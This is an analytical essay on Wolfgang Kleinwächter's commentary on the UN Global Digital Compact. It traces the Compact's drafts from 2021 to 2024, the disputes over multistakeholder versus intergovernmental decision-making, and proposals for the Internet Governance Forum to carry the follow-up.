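# Wolfgang Kleinwächter on the UN Global Digital Compact, 2021–2024

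## The Compact, its drafts and Kleinwächter's part in the debate

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding agreement among United Nations member states on digital cooperation and artificial intelligence. World leaders adopted it in New York on 22 September 2024, as an annex to a longer declaration, the Pact for the Future. It has five objectives: closing digital divides, opening up the digital economy, protecting human rights online, governing data and governing AI. It followed three years of proposals, consultations and negotiations, in which much of the argument was about who should take part in making rules for the Internet.

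Wolfgang Kleinwächter, professor emeritus of Internet policy at the University of Aarhus in Denmark, followed the Compact from start to finish. He spoke at the UN consultations, published his statements and reported on the drafts as they came out. He judged each draft against the Tunis Agenda, a UN agreement from 2005.

### The Tunis Agenda

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. In Geneva, governments agreed on general principles but not on how to govern the Internet, as Kleinwächter recalls in *WSIS+20 a small light of hope in a darkening political landscape*, a post on the Internet industry commentary website CircleID. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, appointed a Working Group on Internet Governance to seek a solution. The group proposed a discussion forum open to everyone with a stake in the Internet. The Tunis summit created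 it as the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which meets every year and takes no binding decisions.

The governments in Geneva had been divided over two ways of making policy. In a multilateral, or intergovernmental, process, only governments negotiate and decide, while a multistakeholder process also includes business, civil society and technical experts. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, is intergovernmental. ICANN, which coordinates domain names and Internet addresses, is multistakeholder. Governments advise its board, but they have no vote and the board need not follow their advice. According to Kleinwächter's CircleID outlook of January 2023, successive ITU leaders, supported by Russia, Saudi Arabia and others, argued for more than twenty years that governments should control domain names and addresses through the ITU.

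The Tunis Agenda accommodated both sides. Paragraph 34 defines Internet governance as the development and application by governments, the private sector and civil society, in their respective roles, of "shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures, and programmes" that shape the Internet's evolution and use. The working group had argued at length over whether to limit the definition to technical resources or also include public policy, and the summit chose the broader definition. Paragraph 35 reserves authority over Internet-related public policy to states as their sovereign right.

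Kleinwächter relies on the definition much more than on the reservation, though he acknowledges both. In January 2023 he wrote that governments had kept primary responsibility for international public policy and had recognised only a need to develop it "in consultation with all stakeholders". He also stretches the definition a little. In *UN and the Global Digital Compact* (2023), a CircleID post with one of his UN statements, he quotes it correctly but also says the Agenda refers to "sharing of decision making". The definition's shared decision-making procedures are weaker than that, since parties can share a procedure under which only some of them decide.

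### Kleinwächter's background and writings

Kleinwächter sat on the working group that prepared the definition. According to his biography on the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) website, he then advised the forum's chair, Nitin Desai, from 2005 to 2010, and founded a summer school on Internet governance and EURODIG, the IGF's European counterpart. He was on ICANN's board from 2013 to 2015 and was special ambassador for the NETmundial Initiative from 2014 to 2016. The initiative shares its name with a 2014 conference in São Paulo that set out multistakeholder principles. He therefore knows from the inside most of the institutions whose future the Compact might affect, but he also helped to build the IGF and the Tunis definition, which he defends against newer proposals.

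Kleinwächter's commentary on the Compact comes mainly in three forms: annual outlooks, published on CircleID each January since 2013; CircleID posts reproducing his statements to UN consultations; and signed reports for DENIC, the registry that runs Germany's .de domain. The outlooks also cover cybersecurity, trade, human rights and many other subjects. The DENIC reports follow the drafts more closely, but they are not a neutral record, because DENIC belongs to the technical community, whose standing in the Compact was in dispute. Their dates also need checking against UN papers.

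In February 2024 he also helped to start an editorial project, which he announced in *Digital Governance Discussion Group (DGDG)* (2024) on CircleID. Its six editors, from India, South Africa, Brazil, China, the United States and Germany, planned to publish more than twenty expert articles before the September summit. Vint Cerf, co-designer of the Internet's basic protocols, had already commented under Kleinwächter's January 2023 outlook that he was sharing it with the IGF's Leadership Panel, a group of senior figures that Cerf co-chaired.

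### From proposal to zero draft

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the Compact in September 2021 in his report *Our Common Agenda*. That November he described it as an agreement among governments, the private sector and civil society, for a summit the UN then planned to hold in 2023.

Kleinwächter took up the idea two months later in CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2022* (2022), subtitled "A Global Digital Compact or a Bifurcated Cyberspace?" He saw two camps forming. About 100 governments had met at the US-hosted Summit for Democracy to discuss alliances for human rights and the multistakeholder approach. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes China and Russia, had discussed new intergovernmental treaties and tighter control of "national Internet segments". He had already likened this division to the Cold War in his first outlook, in 2013. Specialised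 agencies had dealt with such questions in the 2010s, but now presidents and prime ministers did. He wrote that the signals were mixed and declined to predict the outcome.

In his January 2023 outlook, Kleinwächter expected both more cooperation and more confrontation, a mix he called "Coop-Frontation". His hopeful example was the digital package that G20 leaders had agreed by consensus in Bali, two months after their ministers had failed to sign anything. On the other side, he listed the war in Ukraine, the sanctions between Washington and Beijing, and the rivalry of the G7 and the OECD with the BRICS group and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. He doubted that the world would split cleanly into two camps. India's prime minister had attended both the G7 and the Shanghai summits in 2022, and many other countries had no interest in choosing a side. He described the Compact process as "primarily"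 a multistakeholder one, even though governments would adopt the text. By February 2024, he reported that the UN itself described it as primarily intergovernmental.

Sweden and Rwanda ran the process as co-facilitators, and Zambia later replaced Rwanda. (According to Kleinwächter, Guterres appointed the first pair; according to UNCTAD's *Global Digital Compact 'zero draft'* (2024), a set of UN slides, the President of the General Assembly appointed Sweden and Zambia.) Through 2023 they held thematic seminars, or "deep dives". Kleinwächter spoke at the one on Internet governance on 13 April, which more than 500 experts attended, some in New York and some online. In a United Nations letter of April 2024, the co-facilitators told stakeholders that they had received over 550 inputs, representing more than 6,000 entities. Kleinwächter asked from the beginning whether any of this would change the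 text.

In May 2023, before the consultations had finished, Guterres published his own proposals in the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda Policy Brief 5* (2023). According to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* page, they included common standards and industry codes of conduct on harmful content, a declaration on data rights and a possible Global Data Compact. He also suggested a new Digital Cooperation Forum.

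The Freedom Online Coalition is a group of governments that promotes human rights online. In the *FOC-AN Proactive Advice* (2023), its advisory network objected that Guterres had published his brief before anyone had analysed the input, and that his proposals moved from the multistakeholder model towards multilateralism. Kleinwächter made similar complaints. He wrote that the brief ignored the technical community as a group in its own right, and in CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2024* he reported that the proposed forum "didn't get any support". By then, January 2024, he still could not tell from the consultations whether the Compact would be a short statement of principles or a long list of recommendations.

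On 1 April 2024, Sweden and Zambia circulated the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* zero draft (2024), a long version of the Compact. It proposed a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI, a fund, a human rights advisory service, a new office in the UN Secretariat and a review meeting every two years. By the third revision, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), the negotiators had cut back much of this.

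| Subject | Zero draft, 1 April 2024 | Revision 3, 11 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles | 10 | 13 |
| IGF | "a key multistakeholder platform" | "the primary multistakeholder platform" for discussing Internet governance |
| AI panel | Reports every six months | No reporting schedule |
| AI dialogue | Annual | In the margins of existing UN meetings |
| AI funding | A fund with a target of $100 million at launch | A request for financing options |
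| Human rights advice | Proposal for a new UN advisory service | Acknowledgement of the UN human rights office's existing efforts |
| UN office | Recommendation that the Assembly create one | Request for a proposal, after consultation with states |
| Review | Every two years from the 80th Assembly session | One meeting in the 82nd session |

Kleinwächter gave his view of the zero draft in DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to July 2024* (2024). He liked its continuity with WSIS but disliked the new bodies, which he thought could duplicate existing ones and conflict with the IGF. He also reported the fear that an office in New York would become a "new empire" in digital policy at the expense of the UN institutions in Geneva. His description of the document is unreliable in its details. He dates it to the end of April and gives it 17 pages and 13 principles,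 while the UN text has 13 pages and ten principles. Revision 3 does have 13 principles, so he may have been working from a later version.

### Three revisions and a broken silence

Governments held their first reading on 2 and 3 May. The co-facilitators sent out Revision 1 on 15 May, the date on their United Nations cover letter (2024); Kleinwächter puts it at the end of the month. The revision added new commitments and softened some wording. For example, the fifth objective changed from "govern" emerging technologies to "enhance international governance" of them, according to Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024). Kleinwächter thought the revision gave the IGF a stronger role in carrying out the Compact but still contained too many new institutions and processes.

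Kleinwächter was most pleased with Revision 2. *Error 404* (2024), a blog analysis of the negotiations, dates it to 26 June. This fits with the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.2 Matrix* (2024), a paragraph-by-paragraph assessment that the society had ready by 1 July. Kleinwächter reported that the draft strengthened the multistakeholder approach, cut back the new initiatives and referred to the NETmundial process. The reference mattered to him because a second NETmundial conference, in April 2024, had just produced guidelines on how multistakeholder cooperation should work in practice. He wrote that the Internet community generally received the draft well. The New York office, the plan for a review conference in 2027 and the chapters on data and AI remained in dispute.

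Then the co-facilitators tried to close the deal. On 12 July they circulated Revision 3 under a silence procedure, a UN practice by which a text counts as agreed unless a state objects before a deadline. They had not used it for any earlier draft, the Internet Society pointed out in *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024). Nor did they publish the new text. Non-governmental groups complained about this in a *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), which also gives the deadline as 3 p.m. New York time on 16 July. (Kleinwächter has 17 July.)

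Shortly before the deadline, more than ten states objected to the draft. By Kleinwächter's account they included the United States, EU members, Australia, New Zealand, Russia and the G77 group of developing countries together with China. Governments from both of the camps in his January 2022 question had thus rejected the same draft, which the question would not have suggested. He listed disputes over the balance between multilateral and multistakeholder policymaking, the new AI institutions, the role of the IGF and the follow-up.

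At this point he thought the project might fail, and he did not seem to think that would be a disaster. He cited the argument of Konstantin Komaitis, Fiona Alexander and others that a bad Compact could do more harm than good. He saw no acute need to adopt one in 2024, because the WSIS+20 review would return to the same issues the following year. States could move the agreed passages into the Pact for the Future and leave the contested institutions for 2025.

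The co-facilitators chose to keep negotiating and called informal talks among states for 19 August. Kleinwächter reported that they planned no further consultation with anyone else. They eventually held one online on 22 August, where the Indian organisation IT for Change delivered a statement criticising the third revision.

### Adoption

Russia made a last attempt to change the package on the day of adoption, which Kleinwächter describes in DENIC's *Quarterly report 03/2024* (2024). It proposed an addition to the Pact for the Future, and so to everything annexed to it, affirming that an "intergovernmental decision-making process" drives the UN and that the organisation may not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. Iran, North Korea, Syria, Nicaragua and Belarus supported the proposal, but it did not win a majority. The 193 member states then adopted the Pact and the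 Compact, unanimously by his account.

In one sense this settled his 2022 question, since there was now a common text. But the agreement was weak, and within days the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, criticised the Pact's references to the multistakeholder approach and the "excessive involvement" of NGOs that he considered biased. Kleinwächter expected the dispute to continue through WSIS+20 in 2025, the ITU's main conference in 2026 and the review of the Compact in 2027.

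Kleinwächter found the Compact's final wording "very flowery" but thought that it kept the existing balance between governments and everyone else. It bothered him that the reference to NETmundial had been removed and, as he saw it, replaced with "enhanced cooperation", a compromise phrase from the Tunis Agenda that reflects the old controversy over the role of governments. The Compact endorsed multistakeholder governance without setting out a procedure for it, and he judged it neither a step forward nor a step back on that point. Gaballa (2024), in *Looking Beyond the Global Digital Compact*, written for the Internet Society, was similarly reserved about the drafting process, writing that governments had negotiated the text "with limited input from other stakeholders".

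Kleinwächter was slightly more positive about the Compact in a later post on UN cyber diplomacy. The summary on his CircleID page cites the Compact, a cybercrime convention and a system for reporting cyberattacks, all agreed in 2024, as evidence that consensus on global issues was still possible. It adds that their vague wording raises doubts about how well they will work in the long run.

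## Whether consultation gave non-state actors a share in decisions

Kleinwächter's main complaint about the Compact was that the UN asked companies, civil society and technical experts for their views but gave them no share in the decisions. In his UN statement of April 2023, which he published on CircleID, he said that states had agreed in the 2005 Tunis Agenda to share decision-making about the Internet, and that "consulting" is not "sharing". He added that more governments now hold consultations but have no procedure by which the "input" of non-state actors leads to an "impact" on the outcome. By this argument, a Compact on which governments only consulted would fall short of the Tunis commitment. He repeated the argument almost word for word in *The role of governments in policy and regulation in the digital sphere*, an essay for the civil society yearbook GISWatch.

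The argument could fail because states may never have agreed to share decisions, or because stakeholders may have influenced the Compact without any procedure for doing so.

### What states agreed in Tunis

Kleinwächter paraphrases paragraph 34 loosely more than once. He writes of "sharing of decision making", but the paragraph refers to shared procedures rather than shared decisions. When he announced the Digital Governance Discussion Group on CircleID (2024), he put "shared policy developments and decision-making procedures" in quotation marks, though the paragraph does not mention policy development. A month earlier, also on CircleID, he listed open, transparent, inclusive and bottom-up processes among the key elements of the paragraph's definition, which contains none of those words. Paragraph 29 does use "transparent", in the phrase "multilateral, transparent and democratic", which IT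 for Change quotes in an essay on the website Bot Populi (2024).

His reading has some merit, because non-governmental groups help develop the shared procedures, and anyone who helps design a decision procedure has more than a right to be heard. But paragraph 35 still leaves authority over public policy with states.

Kleinwächter concedes most of this. In the GISWatch essay he quotes the reservation for states and acknowledges that the Agenda contains no agreed procedure. He writes that it is unclear how deeply stakeholders should be involved and that this depends on the subject, with governments naturally having a strong role in cybersecurity and technical experts in Internet standards. In CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2023* (2023) he wrote that each government decides for itself how to consult, resulting in "193 governments, 193 different options". Governments can use this discretion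 to exclude organisations. A UN working group on cybersecurity was supposed to involve outside organisations "as appropriate", and he reported that in 2022 Ukraine blocked four Russian NGOs while Russia excluded 29 institutions, including the World Economic Forum.

The claim that states broke an agreement to share decisions is therefore too strong. But states did recognise a need to consult, and people who take part in a consultation can reasonably expect to find out what happened to their views. Kleinwächter's evidence about the Compact matters even by this lower standard.

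### How the UN ran the consultations

Kleinwächter at first expected more than the Tunis text could guarantee. In January 2023 he called the process "primarily" a multistakeholder one. A year later he found it unclear how stakeholders' suggestions would enter the final negotiations, and in February 2024 he wrote that governments had excluded non-state actors from those negotiations altogether. He accepted that governments would adopt the compact but objected that nobody else would help write it.

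Kleinwächter's tone changed after the consultation phase ended. In October 2023, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, told a session in Kyoto that consultations had just finished and negotiations would follow. According to the transcript, the Internet Governance Forum's *Global Digital Compact And Beyond* (2023), he defended the consultations as broad. With a small team and budget, the UN had held eight thematic deep dives and regional meetings in Africa, Latin America and Asia, and had received contributions from more than 7,000 entities, somewhat above the co-facilitators' later figure. These figures measure input, which Kleinwächter did not dispute.

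Other speakers made the same point. Jordan Carter, speaking in a personal capacity, asked governments to move "from consulting us to involving us" and reminded them that stakeholders had been allowed into the room for the WSIS negotiations. Valeria Betancourt of the Association for Progressive Communications complained that civil society still did not know what form the Compact would take or how the UN would use its contributions. Gill replied that nobody had a perfect answer, but he mentioned UN talks on cybercrime, chemicals and autonomous weapons that had included outside experts.

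The later consultations in New York were more formal. On 12 and 13 February 2024, about 50 governments and 50 non-governmental speakers each read out a three-minute statement, which Kleinwächter described on CircleID as "not really a dialog". Later sessions allowed two minutes. DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), a blog post by a research foundation that studies the domain name system, describes the session on 22 August in the same way. CENTR's *Global Digital Compact and IG* (2024) adds that no discussion followed the statements and that the organisers issued no summaries or notes. CENTR represents European domain registries, so it belongs to the same technical community as DENIC, but its account is specific.

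The missing summaries matter more than the short speaking times. Panellists in Kyoto also had only two minutes each, but the Tech Envoy sat on the panel and answered them. In New York it was "not immediately obvious", as CENTR put it, what the co-facilitators had made of the feedback.

Kleinwächter was too pessimistic when he wrote in February 2024 that there were no plans to open the zero draft to public comment. Stakeholders could comment on it, though only in sessions separate from the negotiations. On 23 February the co-facilitators asked for comments on a list of possible elements, and the Internet Society replied in its *Global Digital Compact Written Submission to the Zero Draft* (2024). After the draft came out, the co-facilitators held a session on it with states and stakeholders on 24 April, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Oral Input* (2024). DNSRF reports a further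 round in May, before the negotiations closed to outsiders in July.

The co-facilitators' letters suggest that these comments had less influence as the negotiations went on. In their letter of 1 April, the United Nations (2024) co-facilitators noted a positive response from "many stakeholders" to the possible elements. The zero draft drew on oral and written contributions to the consultations in February and March, according to IISD's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Outlines Objectives, Ways to Achieve Them* (2024). But in the United Nations letter that accompanied Revision 1 in May, the co-facilitators credited only "Member States and observers". Observers, in UN usage, are entities such as the European Union that may attend without a vote. Because a letter to ambassadors is not a full record, the omission does not prove that the co-facilitators ignored what they had heard three weeks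 earlier, on 24 April. But a stakeholder who spoke that day could not tell from the letter whether speaking had made any difference.

Kleinwächter makes his most serious charges in the DENIC report on April to July 2024. He writes that the statements "were largely ignored by governments" and that the Tech Envoy's office wrote the drafts on behalf of the co-facilitators, without formal negotiations on the texts. These charges follow a remark that the process had "come under increasing criticism", and because he does not name the critics, it is hard to tell how much of the passage is his own judgement. He made the complaint about speaking times in his own name elsewhere. The charge that governments ignored the statements goes further than his usual position, which is that no procedure gives the statements any effect. He gives no source for the authorship of the drafts, and his claim that there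 were no formal negotiations fits poorly with the first reading in May, at which delegations explained their written comments on the zero draft.

Some of the input probably affected the Compact. CENTR found its submission partly reflected in the adopted text, which includes multistakeholder cooperation among its principles and names the technical community as a stakeholder. *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Rebecca MacKinnon of the Wikimedia Foundation, who wrote that the Compact incorporated the views of a wide range of non-government groups. She welcomed its support for "digital public goods" such as open-source software and open data, for which her foundation had lobbied. Such matches do not show influence, since governments may have wanted the same things anyway. But non-state actors can have influence without a procedure for it, and Kleinwächter's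 argument tends to treat the two as the same. His case is stronger as a complaint about accountability, because some organisations may have persuaded a friendly delegation while others could not find out whether anyone had considered their views.

### Drafting teams, articles and guidelines

The earliest of several remedies Kleinwächter supported was a Swiss proposal, which he endorsed in April 2023. The co-facilitators planned to write issue papers for a ministerial meeting that September, and Switzerland suggested that teams drawn from all stakeholder groups draft them. This would have given non-state actors a part in drafting while leaving the final decision to governments, so it was compatible even with a strict reading of paragraph 35. It also had a precedent in the working group that drafted the Tunis definition.

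The idea of drafting teams did not get far. Switzerland's *Contribution to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), a submission dated 30 April, calls for an open and inclusive process but does not mention them. In June the chairs of the IGF's Leadership Panel and its Multistakeholder Advisory Group offered the co-facilitators a "lightweight and dynamic model" in which the two bodies would help develop the Compact. Their letter, published by the Internet Governance Forum (2023), cites the same working group as an example of a mixed body that had delivered on time. Kleinwächter writes that the co-facilitators published a short issue paper in September, and he does not mention drafting teams contributing to it.

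His next attempt did not need the UN's consent. In February 2024, the Digital Governance Discussion Group began publishing expert articles on its website, starting with "The Global Digital Compact we Want" by Anriette Esterhuysen, one of the group's editors. The group planned more than 40 articles by December 2025, so that the collection would also serve the WSIS+20 review. Kleinwächter hoped that negotiators would treat the articles as a serious source of inspiration, but they were still free to use or ignore them. By his own argument, the group was producing more input while there was still no procedure for turning input into impact.

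The NETmundial+10 conference adopted the *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines* on 30 April 2024, four weeks after the compact's zero draft, in a statement based on 154 written contributions and comments from more than 700 participants. The guidelines consist of 13 general guidelines, for example that processes should take account of differences in power between participants, and 12 process steps that run from defining the issue to monitoring the results. Kleinwächter (2024), in *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in April 2024*, wrote that they would serve as criteria for measuring how multistakeholder a policy process is, including negotiations among governments. According to NETmundial+10 (2024), however, the statement is non-binding, and the guidelines should serve as "inspiration" for improving multilateral processes. The conference did ask those processes to document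 how they evaluated and used contributions.

Under Step 8, organisers should revise the draft in light of the comments after a consultation, report openly how they considered them, and give their reasons. Sweden and Zambia revised the draft after the session of 24 April, but to complete the step they would also have had to publish a paper with Revision 1 that listed the main comments and their response to each. DNSRF found that stakeholders had repeatedly asked the UN not to create forums that duplicated existing ones. The paper would have explained why Revision 1 still contained so many new bodies. It would not have given anyone outside the governments a vote, but it would have made public what the consultation had changed.

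Consultation did less to give non-state actors a share in decisions after July, when even the drafts were no longer public. Outsiders learned what was in dispute partly from a government official, who wrote on a mailing list that it was fair to assume states had objected on "most issues of importance to us". An unofficial copy of Revision 4 became public on 28 August, six days after the last consultation.

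It is a little unfair to judge the Compact by the São Paulo guidelines, which did not exist when the process began. Kleinwächter acknowledged in CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2025* that they had come too late for the Compact, but wrote that the co-facilitators of the WSIS+20 review should study them. A EuroDIG workshop took up the idea, and its messages, in EuroDIG's *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines* (2025), recommend several of the steps, including feedback from the wider community and open decision-making. By November 2025 Kleinwächter was a member of an Informal Multistakeholder Sounding Board for the review, according to EuroDIG's *Digital Cooperation* page. This gave him a recognised place in the process, though still a consultative one.

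### A verdict on the text

Kleinwächter concludes that the Compact was neither a step forward nor a step back, and he gives his reasons in the DENIC report on the third quarter of 2024. He credits the Compact with reaffirming multistakeholder Internet governance and recognising the technical community as a group in its own right, but faults it for lacking a procedure, for which the São Paulo Guidelines had just offered a model. The same report includes views harsher than his own. Critics feared more bureaucracy and duplication, and the Internet community worried that some governments would use the negotiations to shift the balance of power in their favour.

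Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, another contributor to Hendrix, was less reassured and thought that the Compact's new processes and bodies would move the debate on the Internet's future "deeper into the UN machine". Kleinwächter wrote that governments had created no new intergovernmental bodies for "digital governance", but this holds only if the new AI panel and AI dialogue, which he described a few paragraphs later, are excluded. Elsewhere he insisted that AI belongs under the same broad definition as the rest of Internet governance.

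His verdict is also mostly about what the Compact contains rather than how governments made it. Carter and Betancourt both held up WSIS as a model because it had let other stakeholders into the negotiations. By that standard, the closed talks of July to September 2024 were a step back.

Kleinwächter reported that the word "multilateralism" appears 51 times in the Pact for the Future and its two annexes, and "multistakeholderism" only nine times, which he took as a sign of where things were heading. The count is weak evidence about the Compact. It covers the whole package, most of which deals with other subjects, such as peace and security, and the Pact was meant to revive the multilateral system. He also does not say which forms of the words he counted, which would affect the totals. He presumably included related forms, since the passages he quotes from the Compact use the adjective "multi-stakeholder".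 A count of the Compact alone would be more relevant, but even that would not show who had taken part in a decision.

### Objections to the multistakeholder model

Kleinwächter assumes that a larger share for non-state actors would improve the outcome. Some of his critics doubt this because the non-state actors include the world's largest technology companies. In an early reply to his January 2023 outlook, posted on CircleID, an author who signs a comment as "Klaus" argued that the parties to Internet governance have little or no incentive to extend human rights into cyberspace. The author added that big technology companies had gained an advantage and would try to keep it, while a few people collected the "digital dividend". The author distrusts all the existing players, so does not propose leaving matters to governments, but challenges the idea that these players would reach good decisions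 simply by making them together.

IT for Change developed this criticism in its Bot Populi essay, written during the last weeks of negotiation. It objected to "laissez-faire multistakeholderism", the belief that a public-interest consensus will emerge if everyone simply meets and talks. It argued that, in practice, powerful countries and large companies had dominated the more than 21 global multistakeholder initiatives on digital policy created since about 2000. The draft Compact did not settle who could legitimately represent whom, so big technology companies could claim a seat in the planned working group on data governance. Nobody had explained how the UN would balance competing interests when it consulted stakeholders about the AI panel.

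IT for Change agrees with Kleinwächter about more than its language suggests. Both complain that the Compact lacks a procedure, and both accept that the mix of participants should vary with the issue. But Kleinwächter wants a procedure that gives stakeholders' input an effect, while IT for Change wants one that first decides which stakeholders are relevant and then weighs their interests. The São Paulo Guidelines partly meet IT for Change's concern by asking organisers to consider differences in power and include marginalised groups, but they have no rule for cases in which a company has a large financial interest in the result. Kleinwächter is wary of these companies. He called them monopolists in his 2023 outlook, and he also wrote that private leadership would fail without rules to protect competition and human rights. But his argument about input and impact leaves open whose input should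 have more impact, which is the main question for IT for Change.

Russia objects from the opposite direction, arguing in its failed amendment and elsewhere that the UN is an organisation of states and that the multistakeholder approach undermines it. Kleinwächter reports in his CircleID outlook for 2025 that in October 2024 Russia proposed at the ITU a "distinct intergovernmental political platform" within the UN to discuss and make decisions on Internet governance. Paragraph 35 of the Tunis Agenda gives Russia some support. But consultation doesn't take decisions away from governments, and only governments negotiated and adopted the Compact.

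Few states voted with Russia in September, but many more wanted greater state control. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, reports in *Internet governance interrupted* (2024) that a copy of governments' responses to the zero draft began to circulate just after delegates in São Paulo finished their guidelines. The G77 and China had spent more than a week in New York coordinating a single response, which DFRLab considered an "alarming encroachment" on the Internet's technical architecture. Kleinwächter's remedies would have needed the agreement of these governments, which make up most of the UN's membership.

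## Whether the Internet Governance Forum should carry the follow-up

Kleinwächter wanted the Internet Governance Forum to keep track of the Compact after its adoption. He hoped that this would also fix the forum's main weakness, its lack of influence on decision-makers.

### A forum for discussion only

Kleinwächter explained the IGF's design in his UN statement of April 2023, published on CircleID. The forum's founders feared that it would become an "intergovernmental battlefield" if it could make decisions, so they didn't give it that power. They hoped that people from all stakeholder groups would then speak freely and on an equal footing, and that governments, companies and civil society groups would make better decisions elsewhere because of what they had heard.

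But the people who make those decisions don't have to take notice of the IGF. Kleinwächter calls this a "missing link" between discussion and decision-making, and it resembles his complaint that consultations produce input without impact. In January 2025 he wrote on CircleID that the IGF was virtually absent from the world news and that its messages rarely influenced negotiators or company boards. The previous month's meeting in Riyadh had attracted more than 11,000 participants. In CircleID's *IGF 2024 in Riyadh*, he found the meeting's hundred pages of results confusing and asked for short summaries.

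The UN had already tried to make the forum more relevant. In 2019 a high-level panel recommended an improved version, the "IGF+". Guterres then appointed a Tech Envoy and the Leadership Panel, and the IGF gained a track for members of parliament. Kleinwächter welcomed these steps and thought the Compact could take them further.

### What became of his proposals

Kleinwächter first proposed a "Kyoto Digital Protocol", a joint statement by the IGF that would give the Compact more authority and legitimacy. Ministers were due to discuss the Compact in New York in September 2023, four weeks before the IGF met in Kyoto, and the IGF would respond with a statement prepared under the guidance of its Leadership Panel. Participants in Kyoto did discuss the Compact at length, but in his January 2024 outlook on CircleID he mentions no protocol. He mentions only a much smaller achievement, a letter in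 which the IGF's leadership, rather than the whole community, asked Guterres to strengthen the forum.

Kleinwächter also wanted the IGF to be the "landing place" for the Compact. In January 2024 he wrote that the forum could oversee implementation of the Compact's recommendations and report every year to the General Assembly on the state of digital cooperation. He proposed a slightly smaller role for it in his statement to the UN on 13 February, published on CircleID. He no longer mentioned oversight, and the IGF would prepare the report with the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), the intergovernmental body that monitors the WSIS commitments.

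Others wanted something similar. Komaitis (2024), in *The GDC zero draft*, criticised the first draft for praising the IGF without using its community and knowledge for the follow-up. In August 2024 a coalition of technical operators, mostly domain registries, asked for the IGF to have a key role in the follow-up, according to DENIC. A side-by-side comparison hosted by ICANN (2024) and the adopted United Nations text show that the drafts moved towards this position and then away from it.

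| Version (2024) | IGF's part in the follow-up | Annual policy track at the IGF | Money for the IGF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, April | Stakeholders should use it to advance the commitments on Internet governance | None | No mention |
| Revision 1, May | "Key role" in spreading the Compact's aims | Invitation to establish one | "Financial support" |
| Revision 2, June | "Key role" in implementation and follow-up | Invitation to establish one | "Financial support" |
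| Revision 3, July | "Important role" in implementation and follow-up | Invitation to consider one during WSIS+20 | "Voluntary funding" |
| Adopted text, September | One of the WSIS forums on which governments will build | None | "Voluntary funding" |

Governments assigned the annual report to the UN Secretariat instead. They asked the Secretary-General for a map of who was implementing what, to be included in his existing report on WSIS, and for a progress report before the review in 2027. They asked the CSTD only to consider how it could contribute further.

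Kleinwächter's most ambitious idea was to merge the WSIS objectives with the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, into a single set of "Comprehensive Development Goals" for 2030 to 2045. By the end of 2024 he was calling the new set "Digital Development Goals". He thought negotiators in New York had made a big mistake in 2015 by paying little attention to digital technology when they wrote the current goals. It is too early to call his idea a failure, since the UN will not review the current goals until 2030. The WSIS+20 review took a smaller step in the same direction. According to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*, it requested roadmaps that link the WSIS action lines, the summit's areas of work, to the development goals and the Compact.

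### What new duties might do to the forum

These proposals are in tension with Kleinwächter's own account of why the IGF works. If governments would fight over a forum that takes decisions, they might also fight over one that oversees their commitments. He wanted the annual report to identify weaknesses and recommend "concrete steps". A government criticized in the report would want a say in its wording and would care more about who ran the forum. The IGF could gain influence but lose some of the openness he values.

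The seriousness of this risk depends on what the IGF is asked to do. An annual discussion of the Compact, as in Revision 1, would have changed very little, and a report that only collected contributions would also have been fairly safe. Recommendations in the IGF's name are harder, because somebody has to agree on them and the forum normally produces messages, summaries and transcripts.

Involving the CSTD would have helped connect the follow-up to the General Assembly. According to DENIC, the CSTD's reports already go through the UN's Economic and Social Council to the General Assembly, which adopts a resolution on the subject every year. But the IGF would then have shared authorship of the report with an intergovernmental body, where governments could have bargained over it. Kleinwächter does not discuss this trade-off.

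The IGF was also short of money and staff. In mid-2024 its strategy working group discussed the forum's future, including the idea of turning it into an independent organisation with its own charter and stable funding. A new expert group, modelled on the one that had prepared the Tunis definition, could have worked out the details by 2027. In January 2025 Kleinwächter preferred to extend the existing mandate and attach a "to do list". He feared that a debate about the mandate would waste time and make the IGF a bargaining chip between big powers. His fear was sensible, but it is also a reason not to give the forum duties that governments would want to control.

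Kleinwächter blamed many of the IGF's weaknesses on its budget and called it a "shame" that the largest Internet companies contributed so little. He wanted them to pay more, alongside other donors, so that nobody could "buy" the forum. Critics who think these companies have too much influence over Internet policy would probably find that safeguard too weak.

### The case for a separate forum

In the 2023 United Nations policy brief, Guterres instead proposed an annual Digital Cooperation Forum. He argued that discussions of digital policy were fragmented and irregular, and that several bodies did the same work. He wanted the new forum to be a hub connecting the existing ones, which would help carry out the Compact. The IGF would continue to handle Internet governance, while the new forum would also look for gaps in areas such as data and AI.

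The forum would review progress on the Compact, compare experiences and identify problems that no existing body dealt with, but it would not negotiate outcomes. The UN Secretariat would write an annual report for it, using contributions from an open online platform. An advisory group of governments, non-state actors and UN bodies would help prepare the agenda, with new members every two years.

Kleinwächter thought all of this unnecessary. He wrote that the existing system had weaknesses but worked, and that it had kept homes, schools and shops online through the pandemic. The IGF had already discussed all the issues in the Compact at its 2022 meeting in Addis Ababa, and the UN could improve the IGF by carrying out the IGF+ recommendation. He reported that the new forum had no support. He gave no count, but the adopted Compact does not include the forum.

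The two plans were similar despite this dispute. Each involved an annual meeting open to all groups, with a progress report and no negotiations. The UN therefore seems to have had little need for a second forum, though the proposal doesn't look like a takeover by governments either. Guterres did write that member states should drive the overall framework, which would have worried anyone who shared Kleinwächter's view of the consultations.

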